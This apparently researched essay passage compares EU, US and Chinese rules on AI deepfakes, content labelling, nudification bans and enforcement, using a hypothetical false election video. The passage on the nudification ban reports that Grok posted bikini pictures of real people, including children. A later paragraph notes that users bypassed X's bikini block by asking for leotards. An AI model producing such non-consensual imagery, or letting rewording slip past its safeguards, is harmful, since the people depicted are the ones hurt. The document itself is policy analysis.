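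Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the code requires extensive precautions. They also warn that leaving companies so much discretion could weaken the rules. That discretion is a problem for manipulation because each developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable. A developer with a threshold as high as Google DeepMind's might comply and still release a model that could run any of the influence operations described earlier.

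### Labels and hidden marks

Article 50 requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. The amending law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers of systems on the market before August 2026 until 2 December to add these marks.

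Professional users must label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the provider's hidden mark is not enough. Content can be a deepfake even if nobody meant to deceive. An evidently satirical or artistic work needs only a less intrusive label, unless part of its audience could mistake it for news.

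AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must at least check the facts, and the public must be able to find out who is responsible. The French agency's fake news sites would almost certainly not have qualified for this exception, because an invented reporter can't take legal responsibility. But if a genuine newspaper checks and publishes a propagandist's AI-written article, the article doesn't need a label. The exception covers one of the propagandists' most successful methods, getting invented authors into established outlets.

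### The nudification ban

The Digital Omnibus also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if its product is meant to make such material, or if the product lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using it without significant technical changes. Professional users break the ban only if they use a system to make such material.

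The second rule for providers resembles the moral argument that a supplier should take available precautions against foreseeable misuse. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A developer that releases open weights must also respond to reported misuse, but only with measures that are reasonable for that kind of release.

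The ban would probably miss many of the pictures Grok posted in January 2026, because it covers only images that expose the genitals, the buttocks or a woman's breasts, or that show sexually explicit activity. Some of Grok's bikini pictures may have been revealing enough to count, and those of children may fall under the separate rule on abuse material, but the ban would not cover a typical bikini picture of an adult. The woman in it would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection or harassment law.

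### Platforms and enforcement

A platform's duties over deepfakes posted by others come mainly from the Digital Services Act, because hosting a deepfake doesn't by itself make the platform a deployer under the AI Act. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their services' risks every year, including risks to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. One step they can choose is to prominently mark fabricated images and recordings, whatever software made them. Smaller platforms must deal with reports of illegal content but don't have to assess these wider risks. In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, partly for misleading "verified" badges and a poor archive of advertisements.

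The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act when one company makes both the model and the product, or when the product is part of a very large platform. Grok on X fits both descriptions. The Office can search a company's premises, question its staff and order it to provide access to its systems. If the company disobeys, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

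National authorities are responsible for most other products. The European Commission acknowledged in August that enforcement would depend on whether member states had properly designated and funded these authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues write that AI agents make it harder to divide responsibility between national authorities and the AI Office, which could delay action.

### American rules

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties from platforms that don't.

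The act does not regulate what an image generator may produce, so it helps mainly after an image has been made. It also covers only images that show nudity or sexual conduct, which leaves much the same gap for bikini pictures as the EU's ban. Civil liberties groups object that platforms will delete lawful images because 48 hours leaves little time to check a complaint. That risk is real, but a victim suffers more each day an unlawful image stays online.

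More than two dozen states have laws on election deepfakes. Some ban deceptive videos shortly before a vote, and others require a label. In Texas, it has been a crime since 2019 to create a deepfake video meant to deceive and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The penalty is up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine.

Courts have been sceptical of the broader laws. In 2024, after Christopher Kohls made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, California passed two laws against election deepfakes. A federal judge struck down both in August 2025. The law restricting people who distributed deepfakes violated the First Amendment, and the law requiring large platforms to remove or label them conflicted with Section 230. The distribution law allowed labelled parody, but the required label would have filled the screen of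 Kohls's video.

A modest labeling requirement for paid political ads is more likely to survive a court challenge. The Supreme Court upheld disclaimer rules for political ads in *Citizens United* in 2010, and a labeling requirement doesn't make officials decide whether a claim is true.

States have also made rules for AI companies themselves:

- **Companion chatbots.** New York has since November 2025 required companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. Its attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. California's law, in force since January 2026, adds protections against sexual content for users the company knows are minors. People whom a violation injures can claim at least $1,000 for each one.
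- **Frontier developers.** Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.
- **Hidden marks.** Since August 2026, California has required popular AI services to mark the images, video and audio they generate. The penalty is $5,000 a day for each violation.

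California's frontier law covers catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. It would not normally cover a model that was unusually good at manipulating voters, whereas the EU's code treats such manipulation as a systemic risk.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws that the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies have to obey state laws until Congress or a court sets them aside. The order also proposed federal legislation that would leave state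 child-safety laws in place, so protections for children who use companion chatbots are probably safer than the rules for frontier developers.

### China's labelling chain

China's rules, in force since September 2025, require AI services to put a visible label on content that could mislead the public and a hidden one in the file's metadata. People who post AI-made content must declare it. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers whether a post is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected to be. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge the labels. Penalties come from other laws, including those on cybersecurity.

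In China, a service may omit the visible label if a user asks, but it must explain the user's duties and keep a record for at least six months. The record gives the authorities a way to trace an unlabelled fake, but it could also help them find a government critic. Chinese law separately forbids AI services to produce content that the state considers subversive, so labelling a video that mocks a Chinese leader would not make it lawful.

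### One false video

Suppose a realistic AI-made video appears three days before an election, showing a candidate promising to abolish the state pension. The candidate never made that promise. The table shows who would have to act.

| Party | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company offering the video generator | Add a hidden mark | Add a hidden mark under California law if the service is large enough | Add visible and hidden labels |
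| Paid consultant who makes the video | Add a visible label | Depends on the state | Declare that it is AI-made |
| Unpaid volunteer who makes the video | Nothing under the AI Act | Depends on the state | Declare that it is AI-made |
| Platform | If very large, reduce risks to elections | No general federal duty to label or remove it | Check for a hidden label and tell viewers |
| Viewer who reposts it | Nothing under the AI Act | Usually nothing | Declare that it is AI-made |

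In the EU, the duty to label a deepfake video depends largely on who made it. The European Commission treats someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and shares them on social media as a private user, who has no duty to label them, but treats someone who regularly earns money from such videos as a professional. A political party that hires an agency isn't a deployer, and so doesn't have to label the video, as long as it lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI. The agency would then have to add the label. If the party pays to promote the video, separate EU rules in force since October 2025 require a notice naming the sponsor, whether or not the video is AI-made.

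Suppose the volunteer runs an open-weight model at home and posts the video on a small platform. A developer that publishes only the model, without a finished product, has no duty under Article 50 to mark the model's output. The volunteer doesn't have to label the video, and the small platform doesn't have to assess its effect on the election. The platform may have to remove the video if someone reports it and the content is illegal, for example as defamation. Otherwise, the pension video can legally circulate without any sign that it is fake.

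The EU could close part of this gap by requiring anyone who posts a realistic deepfake of a candidate shortly before an election to label it. That would put a small burden on volunteers and leave them free to post the video. But platforms would need a way to check whether a video is a deepfake, and the hidden marks used to identify AI-generated video are easy to avoid.

Even if everyone complied with the labelling duties, viewers would learn only that the video was AI-made. The duties don't require anyone to tell viewers that the candidate never made the promise. A label on the Paxton campaign's video of James Talarico would not have shown which words were his and which had been changed.

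### Are the rules too heavy or too weak?

Labels can burden honest speech too, since viewers distrust labelled videos even when the footage is genuine. Satirists may also lose some of their audience if they have to announce the joke. The EU's lighter rule for satire helps only when the joke is evident, and people sometimes briefly believe the best parodies. I still think a short label is a reasonable requirement for using a real candidate's face and voice, because the speaker remains free to publish. A ban on false political content is much harder to justify, because officials would have to decide which claims about the politicians they work for are false.

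Smaller companies complain about the cost of complying. In its July amendment, the European Union accepted that the AI Act had created a heavier burden than expected, partly because technical standards were late, and it postponed other parts of the Act. But a company with only a few employees can run a nudification app that harms thousands of people. If the company has annual revenue of €2 million, the lower limit for small companies restricts its fine to 7% of that, or €140,000. The power to take the app off the market will often deter such a company more than the fine.

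Companies also have to guess what terms such as "significant harm" and "reasonable and adequate" safeguards mean. A precise list would be easier to follow but easier to evade. When X stopped Grok from producing bikini pictures, for example, users could still get pictures of people in leotards. Regulators would do better to publish guidance with examples before a rule takes effect. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines for the nudification ban until 8 January 2027, more than five weeks after the ban began.

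Enforcement is the more serious weakness. Authorities can fine OpenAI or X because they know who runs these companies and where to find them. The AI Act also covers foreign users who direct deepfakes at Europeans, but a Russian intelligence officer using a false name is unlikely to label a deepfake or pay a fine. Regulators can then act only against the companies whose models and platforms the officer uses, or only against the platform if the officer runs a downloaded model.
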